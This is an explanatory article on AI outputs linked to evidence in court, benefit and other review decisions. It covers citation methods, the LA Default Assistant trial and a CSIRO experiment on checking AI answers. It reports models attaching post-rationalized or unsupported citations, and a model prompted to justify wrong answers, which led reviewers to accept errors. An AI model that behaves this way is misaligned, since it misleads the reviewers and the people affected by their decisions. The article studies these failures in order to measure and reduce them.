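# Evidence-linked outputs from AI assistants in high-stakes review decisions

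## What an evidence-linked output is and what a reviewer does with it

An evidence-linked output is an AI-written text in which each statement has a link to a specific passage, table or record that the reader can open. An unsourced answer gives a conclusion, summary or score without one. Courts, asylum offices, hospitals and regulators now use AI assistants that produce both kinds of output to help staff review files. Most of these assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and write replies to requests.

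Suppose a woman appeals against the refusal of a disability benefit, and her file runs to 60 pages. One assistant tells the tribunal officer, in a fluent paragraph, that she has had back pain since 2021, can walk about 50 metres and went back to part-time work in March. A second assistant gives the same findings but links each to its source, which is a hospital letter on page 14, a medical assessor's report on page 31 and a letter from her employer on page 42. The officer opens page 42 and reads that the employer offered part-time hours from March. Nothing in the letter shows that she accepted. With only the first output, the officer would have had to search the file to learn this or take the claim on trust. On page 55, a nurse records that the woman needs help to wash and dress. Neither assistant mentions this, and none of the second assistant's links lead to that page.

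The officer is making a review decision, in which a person checks a file, claim or recommendation against evidence and then accepts, rejects or amends it. There is no agreed threshold for calling such a decision high-stakes. It depends partly on how much a mistake would harm the person concerned and partly on whether anyone else is likely to catch it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, mention lost wages and lost homes among the consequences of American civil cases. In many of these cases the defendant never contests the claim, so the court is the only check on it.

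### Three ways of making links

The most common design is retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents before writing an answer. Software splits the file into chunks, often a page or a paragraph each, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then adds the few chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's to the model's instructions. The model writes its answer from those chunks. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) found that 58% of the designs that draw on outside evidence retrieve it before writing. They point out that retrieval alone produces no links. The developer has to add a step, usually an instruction to put a chunk's identifying number after each sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023)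 introduced the first automatic benchmark for text with citations.

The procedure does not guarantee that the number after a sentence refers to the chunk the sentence came from. A model can produce a statement from what it learned in training and then cite whichever chunk looks close. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing method of measuring it and found a lower rate, roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. Training that rewarded models for correct answers did not lower the rate.

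Post-rationalized links are less of a problem for the officer reviewing the case than for whoever examines it later. If page 31 supports the sentence, it does so whether or not the model used that page. But a later examiner relies on the audit trail, a record from which a third party can reconstruct what the AI produced, what evidence it used, and what the person changed. Post-rationalized links make the record of what evidence the AI used unreliable.

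Other systems write first and look for sources afterwards. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes one that has the advantage of working on finished text from any model. It searches for evidence on the text's claims and edits whatever the evidence doesn't support, while keeping the rest as close to the original as possible. The risk is that the search finds a source that matches a claim's wording but doesn't support it. A search for support for "she went back to part-time work in March" will turn up the employer's letter, because the letter mentions part-time work and March. If the editing step misses that the letter only offers her the work, the output will link a wrong sentence to a source that appears to support it.

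Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, nearly always on the same small model. On one set of questions, the most elaborate version of citing afterwards reached 75% of the sources that an ideal answer would cite, against 37% for the most elaborate version of citing while writing. On a fact-checking set, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but reached only 27% of the expected sources, while citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and reached 74% of the sources. The 94% and 27% are hard to interpret together because the paper defines correctness partly through recall, and defines recall in almost the same words as the share of expected sources reached. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work, but that seems premature for file review. Their human assessors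 scored citation hallucination, meaning invented sources or sources from outside the collection, at 37% for citing afterwards and 41% for citing while writing, and both rates are too high for a court to work with. Their better-supported finding is that search quality mattered more than when the citations were added. On the fact-checking set, adding retrieval raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%.

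The third method starts from quotations. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, split the work into steps:

1. The model copies out passages that bear on the task. Software looks for each one in the source by matching the text, and drops any it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the surviving passages into ordered groups, one group for each sentence to come.
3. The model writes sentence by sentence. In their notation it maximizes p(s<sub>i+1</sub> | s<sub>1:i</sub>, C<sub>i+1</sub>), where s<sub>1:i</sub> are the sentences so far and C<sub>i+1</sub> is the group of passages for the next one.

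Each sentence then links to the passages in its group. Worledge and colleagues used the same approach for their California court assistant, which extracts quotes, looks for them in the case file, discards those it cannot find, and writes from the rest.

Slobodkin and colleagues compared their method with one that cites whole documents. In question answering, their method's cited text was about 45 times shorter. With it, annotators took 35 seconds instead of 59 to check whether the citations supported an answer, and 22 instead of 47 for a summary. The share of fully supported sentences rose from 87.6% to 94.4% in question answering but fell from 89.3% to 79.9% in summaries. Some of that fall is less serious than it sounds, because about 42% of the sentences that lacked full support had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same or the next sentence of the source. But a model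 that merges several quotations into one sentence tends to add a little that none of them contains.

Few studies link to passages as short as a sentence. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs, and 12% cited sentences. If a citation points only to "the medical records", the officer still has to do most of the searching.

### Fabricated citations, unsupported citations and omissions

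A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist. A person or a program can detect one immediately by opening the link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten models and agents. They looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as fabricated if there was no archived copy to show that the page had once existed. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of addresses were fabricated, depending on the system. Most of those systems are now well out of date, but the remedy is still relevant. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing their own links, dead addresses fell below 1%. Fabricated citations to a closed file are even easier to detect, since a program can flag a citation to page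 72 of a 60-page file.

An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the statement, as in the example of the employer's letter on page 42. Somebody has to read the source to detect the problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and write a cited report. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims were supported by the page. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more searching, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links kept working and stayed on topic.

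Those figures probably overstate the fault somewhat, because the scoring program applied a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it, and the AI judge marked uncertain cases as failures. Reviewers should still worry about the pattern, because a hurried person takes a working link to a relevant page as proof.

A failed link does not show that the statement is false, either. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. They distinguish hallucinations, where nothing in an agent's input supports the sentence, from citation mistakes, where the agent relied on material that already lacked a source, dropped the citation, or carried over only some of the citations it needed. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report arose in the agent that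 assembles it, and only about 31% of those were hallucinations. The components that handled one document at a time did best, with mistakes in 1% to 15% of sampled sentences, compared with 62% in AI-Q's summaries of several documents at once. A benefit file with a dozen documents by different people requires a good deal of summarizing across documents.

A link starts from a statement, so a fact that the output leaves out has no link for the reviewer to open. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) says that an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". The officer might find the nurse's note by luck, if a link took her to page 54 and she read on. Otherwise she will decide without it, even if every link in the output is sound.

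A reviewer has to start with the source to find an omission. Karkehabadi and colleagues change one fact in the source, say "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the same summary. The probability should drop if the summary contains the fact and hardly change if it doesn't. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the score's ranking of the summaries rated 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler version of the score reached only 0.59 to 0.62 after the researchers corrected for mere changes of wording. Someone must also name the fact beforehand, which is most of the difficulty in a real file.

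### Citation precision, citation recall and coverage

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later work has largely adopted. Citation recall is the share of statements that their links fully support. Citation precision is the share of links that support the statement they accompany. Every statement about the outside world counts towards recall, even an obvious one, because it may not be obvious to every reader. A system could raise its recall by linking every sentence to every document in the file, but its precision would fall sharply.

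A link that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the links together support the whole statement and no single link does so alone. Precision is (T<sub>fs</sub> + T<sub>ps</sub>) / N, where T<sub>fs</sub> is the number of links that give full support, T<sub>ps</sub> is the number of partial links that qualify, and N is the total number of links.

Suppose the second assistant's full report on the benefit appeal contains ten statements and ten links. Five statements have one link each, and each link fully supports its statement. A sixth has two links, each supporting a different half of it. Three have one link each that doesn't support the statement, and the last has no link. Six of the ten statements are fully supported, so citation recall is 60%. Seven of the ten links support all or part of their statement, so citation precision is 70%.

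Coverage is the share of the material facts in the record that the output reports. If the record holds five facts that bear on the appeal and the output reports three, coverage is 60%. Coverage is independent of recall and precision. For the same record, an output with one correctly linked sentence about one material fact would score 100% on both but 20% on coverage.

The first audit with these measures dates from early 2023, when Liu and colleagues found average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% in four AI search engines. Responses that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Hirsch and colleagues note that citation recall has since become the standard test of factual quality for research agents. Coverage is not a standard measure, and writers use the word for different things. Saxena and colleagues use it to mean the share of expected citations that appear.

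Part of the difficulty is deciding what is material. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for hospital summaries, makes this a separate step. It scores each sentence of the patient's notes for whether it belongs in a summary, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and shows the clinician those missing from the AI summary. A longer list catches more omissions but takes longer to read. The scores are based on clinicians' past summaries, which is sensible, though facts that clinicians habitually leave out will presumably score low.

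None of the measures tests whether what a source says is true. The officer can confirm from page 31 that the assessor wrote "50 metres", but must still decide whether the woman can walk that far.

### When a link makes checking worthwhile

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Automation bias is a tendency to defer to a recommendation because a machine produced it. It is one possible cause of overreliance, but it is hard to distinguish from other causes in experiments that record only what people accepted. An officer might let the sentence about March stand because she trusts computers too much or because she wants to finish work quickly, and such an experiment would record both cases the same way.

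Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by results alone. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. This is a fair way to judge the reviewer, but it does little for the person whose case was decided wrongly. It also assumes that someone knows both accuracy rates, which is true in few offices.

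Fok and Weld's main argument is that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This is the best available reason to expect links to help. If an AI is asked whether a maze has a way out, a bare "yes" leaves the person to solve the maze or trust the machine, while a "yes" with the path drawn in takes seconds to check. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, most of which showed people the features that had influenced the AI, no such gain was clearly due to the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, knowing the results, so the tally is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

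The maze also shows that links cannot verify every kind of claim. One failed path does not prove that there is no way out. Similarly, a link can show that the file contains a hospital letter, but the statement "the file contains no evidence of treatment" has no passage to link to. Nor can one path show which of three exits is nearest, because the person needs to compare the paths to all three. Many review decisions require this kind of comparison. To decide whether the evidence as a whole supports an appeal, a reviewer has to weigh both sides, and an accurate quotation from one side can mislead. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that highlights several warm phrases in a film review and reports a favourable verdict, although the critic ended by calling the film terrible.

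Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed the idea into a theory of effort and tested it in five maze studies with 731 people. In this theory, people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of simply agreeing. Support should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than starting again. In the first study, 340 participants chose among four exits with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time, and half of them also saw the AI's path. Seeing the path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, but made no difference on small and medium ones. The researchers had expected an effect on the medium mazes too. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to read, and it also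 fell when participants were paid more for correct answers.

By this account, links should help most when the relevant passage is short but takes a long time to find, such as one decisive line in a 60-page file. They may not help at all with a two-page letter. However, errors were easier to spot in the mazes than in real files, because the AI's path visibly crossed a wall whenever it was wrong. The letter on page 42 has no such obvious sign of an error, so the reviewer has to notice the word "offered".

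A reviewer may skip even a quick check. If one statement in twenty is wrong and each check takes half a minute, she spends ten minutes for every error she finds, and longer if the tool is more accurate. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people opened any of the listed sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Even a visible warning may have little effect on what reviewers do. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited AI-written scholarly text, once with ordinary citations and once with an interface that marked unsupported claims and showed which source content the AI had left out. They trusted the AI less with the second interface, but the amount they changed in its text was not measurably different.

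## Debt-collection judgments in a California court: recommendations with quoted evidence

A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff made because the defendant never answered the claim. In a California debt case, the collector must wait at least 30 days after delivering the court papers before asking the court to order payment. After getting the judgment, the collector may be able to take the money directly from the person's pay or bank account, according to California Courts' *What to expect if you default in a debt case*. Some people don't respond because they accept that they owe the money, and others because they can't afford a lawyer.

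Defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool called the Default Assistant to help court staff check uncontested claims, and tested it on real case files. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* revises their earlier paper on the same assistant, and some of the figures differ between the two.

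### What the court must check, and what it let through

The tool handles claims by debt buyers, which are companies that buy unpaid accounts from lenders and then collect on them. California sets them stricter rules than most plaintiffs. Under the state code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces, a court may not enter a default judgment for a debt buyer that has not submitted sworn business records and a copy of the contract or an equivalent document. The complaint must also state certain facts about the debt, which FindLaw lists. Worledge and colleagues worked with judges and court attorneys to group the checks into seven requirements:

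- **Request matches complaint:** the debt buyer asks for no more money than its complaint did, and for legal costs only if the complaint mentioned them.
- **Agreement to the debt:** the complaint includes a contract, or a monthly statement that shows a purchase, payment or balance transfer.
- **Sworn declaration:** someone who knows the business records has signed a statement under penalty of perjury.
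- **Charge-off balance:** the complaint gives the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and sworn evidence supports it.
- **Last payment date:** the complaint gives the date, sworn evidence supports it, and the debt buyer sued within four years of it.
- **Debtor's address:** the complaint gives the last address that the lender had, and sworn evidence supports it.
- **Chain of title:** the complaint names everyone who has bought the debt since the write-off, and sworn evidence supports the list.

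A case file averages about 55 pages, some of them scanned images. The court sends up to 30,000 debt requests a year to its staff, whose attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Stanford's Rhode Center, which runs the project with the court, describes the court as a national leader for having staff check these requests at all. The workload is probably still growing, since debt lawsuits rose again across the country in 2025, according to *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), an article by the American research charity Pew.

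In the first version of their paper, Worledge and colleagues audited 100 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that the court should have made the debt buyer amend its case first in 37, reduced the sum in four, and refused judgment outright in four, for example because the debt buyer sued too late. In the revised audit of 188 granted cases, the rates were 32%, 10% and 4%.

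The largest group is the least alarming because it involves technical faults that a debt buyer could probably fix, after which it would often get its judgment anyway. The cases that the court should have refused are more serious, but they make up only 4% of the 188, or seven or eight cases. Worledge and colleagues estimate that Los Angeles may issue more than a thousand erroneous debt judgments a year, which is plausible but rough. The most telling finding comes from a random sample of just over 90 requests, in which six had defects serious enough for refusal but the court refused none on these grounds.

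Law students trained by a practising lawyer set the correct answers for the audit. Three students read each case, spending about 14 minutes each, and the majority view counted as correct. They gave the same answer on the last payment date 88% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for the last payment date and 0.50 for the charge-off balance. Some of the "errors" in the audit, and in the experiment that used the same answers, are therefore probably cases on which careful readers would disagree.

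### From a scanned file to a recommendation

The Default Assistant belongs to the family of systems that start from quotations. It processes a file in six steps:

1. Character-recognition software from Microsoft turns the scanned pages into text and preserves the layout of tables and headings.
2. The system splits the text at page boundaries, so that tables stay whole, and indexes the pages for retrieval.
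3. It breaks each requirement into narrower questions, such as whether the complaint gives a date of last payment. For each question it retrieves the four or ten pages that best match a query the researchers wrote in advance.
4. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies out the quotations and tables it needs to answer the question.
5. Software looks for each of these in the original file, allowing for small differences in characters and spacing. It replaces the model's copy with the exact wording of the file and discards anything it cannot find.
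6. The model receives only the surviving quotations and tables. It answers "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and writes a short explanation that cites them.

If the answer to any of the narrower questions is "Not Satisfied", the whole requirement fails. The reviewer sees the recommendation, the explanation and the quotations, and can open the original page with the quoted passage highlighted. In one example, the explanation gives 4 December 2022 as the date of last payment, and the supporting sentence from page 2 of the complaint appears beneath it, so a reviewer can check the date in seconds.

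The fifth step should remove nearly all fabricated citations, but not unsupported ones. A quotation can appear word for word in the file and still refer to a different account or date. The step also can't help when the model never received the right page. "Not Satisfied" often means that some evidence is missing, and the system concludes this after reading four or ten of 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues say that retrieval failures were rare in their 20 development cases, but they had also used those cases to improve their queries. They measured how often the recommendations were right but did not report citation precision or recall.

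A mistaken "Satisfied" is more dangerous for the defendant than a mistaken "Not Satisfied," which prompts the reviewer to look for the missing evidence. The mistaken "Satisfied" comes with a real quotation from the file, so a reviewer with four minutes has little reason to look further.

### The experiment with law students

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students for a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, designed with a court attorney who specializes in these reviews, and included practice on real files. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to two rooms. Both groups had the same case files, checklist of requirements and ten-minute countdown for each case, but only one group saw the assistant's recommendations and quotations.

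Each student had 12 cases to review. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. The first version of the paper compares 217 evaluations in each group. The revised version compares 204 in each group, after the researchers removed some cases from the sample. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 evaluations, nearly twice as many as the comparison uses, and neither version explains the difference.

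Students with the assistant were about 94% accurate on the average requirement, compared with about 88% without it. This gain of 5.3 percentage points cut errors by almost half. They were also 25.9% faster, and both differences are statistically significant. In the first version, the accuracy gain was 4.9 points and the time saving was the same. Students' confidence in their answers did not change significantly.

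The tool saves about 13 seconds per requirement. Over seven requirements, that shortens a review from just under six minutes to a little over four, which is about as long as the court's attorneys already spend. At this court, then, the tool might improve the quality of reviews more than their speed.

Results varied a good deal by requirement. This table uses the revised figures, and "defects" are evaluations in which the requirement was not in fact met.

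| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy, student alone | Accuracy, assistant alone | Accuracy, student with assistant | Defects caught, student alone | Defects caught, student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% | 68% | 63% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
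| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% | – | – |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% | – | – |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 61% | 94% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements, where errors fell by 47% to 62%. Students also saved 30% to 34% of their time on these requirements, which all involve searching many pages for one fact. For agreement to the debt, where the evidence is in one predictable place, students saved only 7% of their time, which was not statistically significant.

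Pew reports that the tool can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%, which are easy to mistake for averages. In the tool's first version, errors fell by 53% for the charge-off balance requirement, and time fell by 33% for the last payment date requirement. Across all requirements in that version, errors fell by roughly two-fifths and time by about a quarter.

In the first version, students with the assistant caught a smaller share of the defects on two requirements. The share fell from 75% to 67% for the debtor's address, a difference of two defects, and from 82% to 76% for the charge-off balance, a difference of one. In the revised version, the charge-off result is reversed, and the share falls only for the address, by one defect. The experiment had too few defective cases to show whether the assistant makes reviewers miss more or fewer defects on a given requirement.

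The same caution applies to the most serious defects, those that should have led to refusal. Students with the assistant caught 82% of them and students without it caught 73%, but there were only 11 such defects, so the difference is one case.

The assistant alone correctly judged whether the request matched the complaint 93% of the time, compared with 91% for students who used it. Accuracy is misleading here because it hardly changed when students used the assistant, even though they caught about 17 of the 18 defects instead of about 11. They also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests, which offset the gain. The six extra defects matter far more to a defendant than the overall score, because in each of those cases the debt buyer asked for more than it was entitled to.

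In the first version of the paper, the table and text disagree about this result for defects that should lower the sum. The table correctly shows that with the assistant, correct rejections rose by 64%, from 58% of the defective cases to 95%, while wrongful rejections became slightly more common. The text wrongly states that the assistant reduced wrongful rejections by 64%. In the revised version, the rise in correct rejections is 55%, and the text agrees with the table.

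### Defects caught and false alarms on the last payment date

Worledge and colleagues also report the precision and recall of the students' rejections, which are separate measures from citation precision and citation recall. Recall is the share of defects that students rejected, and precision is the share of their rejections that were correct. Together they give the number of false alarms, or valid items that a student rejected.

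In the revised figures, each group made 204 decisions about the last payment date, and 32 of these involved a defect. Unaided students had a recall of 0.91, so they caught about 29 of the 32 defects. Their precision was 0.41, meaning those 29 made up 41% of their rejections, so they made about 71 rejections, of which 42 were false alarms. Assisted students had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.57, so they caught about 31 defects and made about 54 rejections, of which 23 were false alarms.

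The pattern was the same in the first version, which had 35 defects on this requirement. Unaided students caught about 32 of them and raised about 44 false alarms, while assisted students caught about 34 and raised about 24 false alarms.

Most of the ten-point gain in accuracy therefore came from avoiding false alarms. The same calculation across all seven requirements gives a similar result. Of 89 defects, unaided students caught about 67 and assisted students about 75, while false alarms fell from about 144 to about 76. Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students caught were violations of one requirement, that the request match the complaint.

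False alarms delay valid claims and give the court a second review to do. But they are hardly the problem in Los Angeles, where the audit found that the court refused almost no requests. Worledge and colleagues suggest that because the students were so ready to reject requests, the assistant had less room to improve detection than it would have with court staff. They may be right, but staff who are used to approving requests might approve them even when the assistant flags a problem. The experiment provides no evidence either way.

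Average accuracy is also a poor measure of detection when defects are this rare. The 89 defects were spread over 1,428 decisions in each group. A student who marked every requirement as satisfied without opening a file would have scored about 94%, the same as the assisted students, while catching no defects.

### How much of the gain came from the quotations

The tool as a whole helped, but the experiment did not measure how much the links contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without the quotations. The assistant's accuracy averaged about 93%, so students who copied every recommendation would have gained more than four of the 5.3 points without reading any quotations. Assisted students did about one point better than the assistant, but Worledge and colleagues did not find that difference statistically significant.

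In the revised paper, Worledge and colleagues found that assisted students corrected most of the wrong recommendations. Unaided students, who never saw the recommendations, tended to get slightly more of the same items right, which suggests some overreliance. The benefit from correct recommendations was larger than this loss.

Something therefore helped the students tell good recommendations from bad ones. The quotations are the obvious candidate, but the written explanation may have been enough in some cases, and both groups could also read the file. The website recorded each student's decisions, time and confidence, but Worledge and colleagues do not report how often students opened the highlighted pages.

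The gains were largest for requirements where the evidence was short and hard to find, as one would expect if links help by making checks easier. But two of those requirements, the last payment date and the charge-off balance, were also where the assistant most outperformed the unaided students, so simply copying its answers would have produced much the same pattern.

In an earlier experiment cited by Worledge and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlights or AI summaries. Highlights reduced the time students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This supports pointing reviewers to the original text, although highlights on a document are a different aid from a recommendation with quotations beneath it.

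Unfinished work was automatically marked "satisfied", which complicates the comparison further. Students without the assistant were slower, so they were more likely to run out of time. Because about 94% of requirements were met, the automatic mark was usually correct and would have raised the unaided group's accuracy. It was always wrong on defective items, so it would also have lowered the number of defects that group caught. The size of either effect is unknown because neither version of the paper reports how often students ran out of time.

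Worledge and colleagues call their test conservative because the students had more time than court staff and a checklist that isn't standard at the court. Both advantages probably helped the unaided group more. Under a four-minute limit, unaided reviewers would presumably miss more, so the assistant might look better by comparison. But assisted reviewers would have less time to open the quotations and would be more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

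The students were also new to the work, whereas court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases. Experienced staff might spot bad recommendations sooner, or they might benefit less from good ones. Four hours is too short for habits to form. A reviewer who has seen the assistant get the charge-off balance right in 200 files may well stop reading the quotations, and could then miss an error in the next file. Worledge and colleagues describe long-term overreliance and underreliance as open questions.

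### Equal treatment and shared mistakes

To see whether the assistant treats defendants differently by race or gender, Worledge and colleagues replaced the defendants' names in 155 case files. They ran each file eight times, with names commonly associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men or women. The largest average difference in accuracy between any two groups was 0.76 percentage points, and an equivalence test put all the differences within two points.

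This is good evidence that names alone do not affect the recommendations much, which makes sense when the questions concern dates, balances and signatures. The test did not cover addresses or spending patterns, which can also indicate race and which the researchers left for future work. It also did not include human reviewers, so it is not evidence about their part of the process.

A shared tool can also repeat the same mistake across many cases, even if it treats everyone alike. In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026), the California judge Karin Schwartz argues for court tools that review default requests and link their findings to the record, so that judges can check the work. She also warns that a mistake built into a court-wide tool would recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. If the query for the last payment date tends to retrieve the wrong page for one lender's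 statements, every defendant with a debt from that lender faces the same error. Reviewers would have to open the quotations to find it.

Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would change what counts as adequate evidence. Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant so that developers can add or remove each requirement separately, but they accept that writing the court's rules into software makes them harder to change.

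### Whether the court study has begun

The revised paper describes a year-long study at the court as the next step and says the team is still planning it. In August 2026, Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced a new grant for tests in real court settings and said the team was "piloting and evaluating" the Default Assistant and two other tools. The funder's project page, Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, also describes a pilot. Neither gives a start date or any results for the year-long study, so a pilot appears to be under way, but there is no confirmation that the study has started.

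The court is also piloting a separate AI tool, from a company called Learned Hand, that does clerk work for judges. LAist, a local news outlet, reports that the pilot began in February. Its results will not answer the question about default judgments. So far, all the evidence on how reviewers perform with the Default Assistant comes from law students in one four-hour session.

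## Passages, explanations or the whole document: an experiment in catching AI errors

The court experiment did not show how much the quotations helped. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared different kinds of support. They asked 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had supposedly taken from news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants were given the full article, three passages from it, or an AI's explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, but estimates from the published averages suggest that people with passages caught about 81% of the wrong answers, compared with only about 40% for people with explanations.

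### How the researchers made the answers and the support

The three articles came from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, and each described research on a threatened animal. GPT-OSS 20B, a small language model from OpenAI, extracted five details from each article: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. A researcher checked these 15 answers and found them all correct, which left participants with no errors to catch. So the team asked for a second set of answers that were plausible but wrong, and edited them to match the correct ones in format and detail.

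Some of the wrong answers were far from the truth. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the wrong answer gave the study's location as Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland. Others took closer reading to catch. The article reported that leaving food out for predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. In the wrong version, the feeding raised breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

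Each participant judged 15 answers with the same kind of support throughout. The article group had a searchable PDF. For the passages group, the researchers used BM25, a formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query. The query combined the name of the detail with the AI's answer, and participants saw the three highest-ranked paragraphs. When the AI's answer was wrong, the query included that wrong answer, so the paragraphs it found did not necessarily contain the right one.

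For the explanation group, GPT-OSS 20B read the article and wrote an explanation of each answer. Its prompt was to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants didn't know about this prompt, and their instructions said that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. They had good reason to expect an independent check, but the explanations came from the same model as the answers, and it had been prompted to defend them.

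### Estimating how many errors each group caught

There were 54 people in each group. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 7, and the times cover correct judgments only.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

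Explanations saved 20 seconds per judgment, and the loss of accuracy that came with them could be chance, since the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The first two rows alone might therefore favor explanations, but the third row shows a risk. The group given explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers when only about 70% were correct, so it must have accepted many wrong ones.

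Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to estimate the error detection rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers reject. Let r be the share of right answers that a group accepted and e the share of wrong answers that it rejected. With 70% of answers right and 30% wrong:

- Accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3e
- Acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − e)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes r and leaves 0.6e − 0.3. Therefore:

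e = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 40%. The same formula gives 74% for the article group and 81% for the passages group. Putting e back into the first equation gives r, which is 91% with the article, 84% with passages and 98% with explanations. For every 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, the results would look like this:

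| Per 100 answers | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 22 | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 17 | 19 |

These are estimates because 30% was an average across participants, and the researchers later dropped some responses. If the true share of wrong answers were 27% or 33%, the detection rates would change by about three percentage points at most. Irons and colleagues also measured detection directly and report that the explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passages group. (The paper misprints the name of the passages group in the sentence reporting this.) Both gaps are very large for an experiment of this kind, and they fit the estimated differences of 33 and 40 percentage points. The researchers report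 no test of the smaller gap between the passages and article groups, which may be due to chance.

The totals are close because the groups made opposite mistakes. People with explanations accepted nearly everything, so they rarely rejected a right answer. People with passages were suspicious and rejected 11 right answers in every 100. As with the debt judgments, accepting a wrong answer is usually more serious than rejecting a right one.

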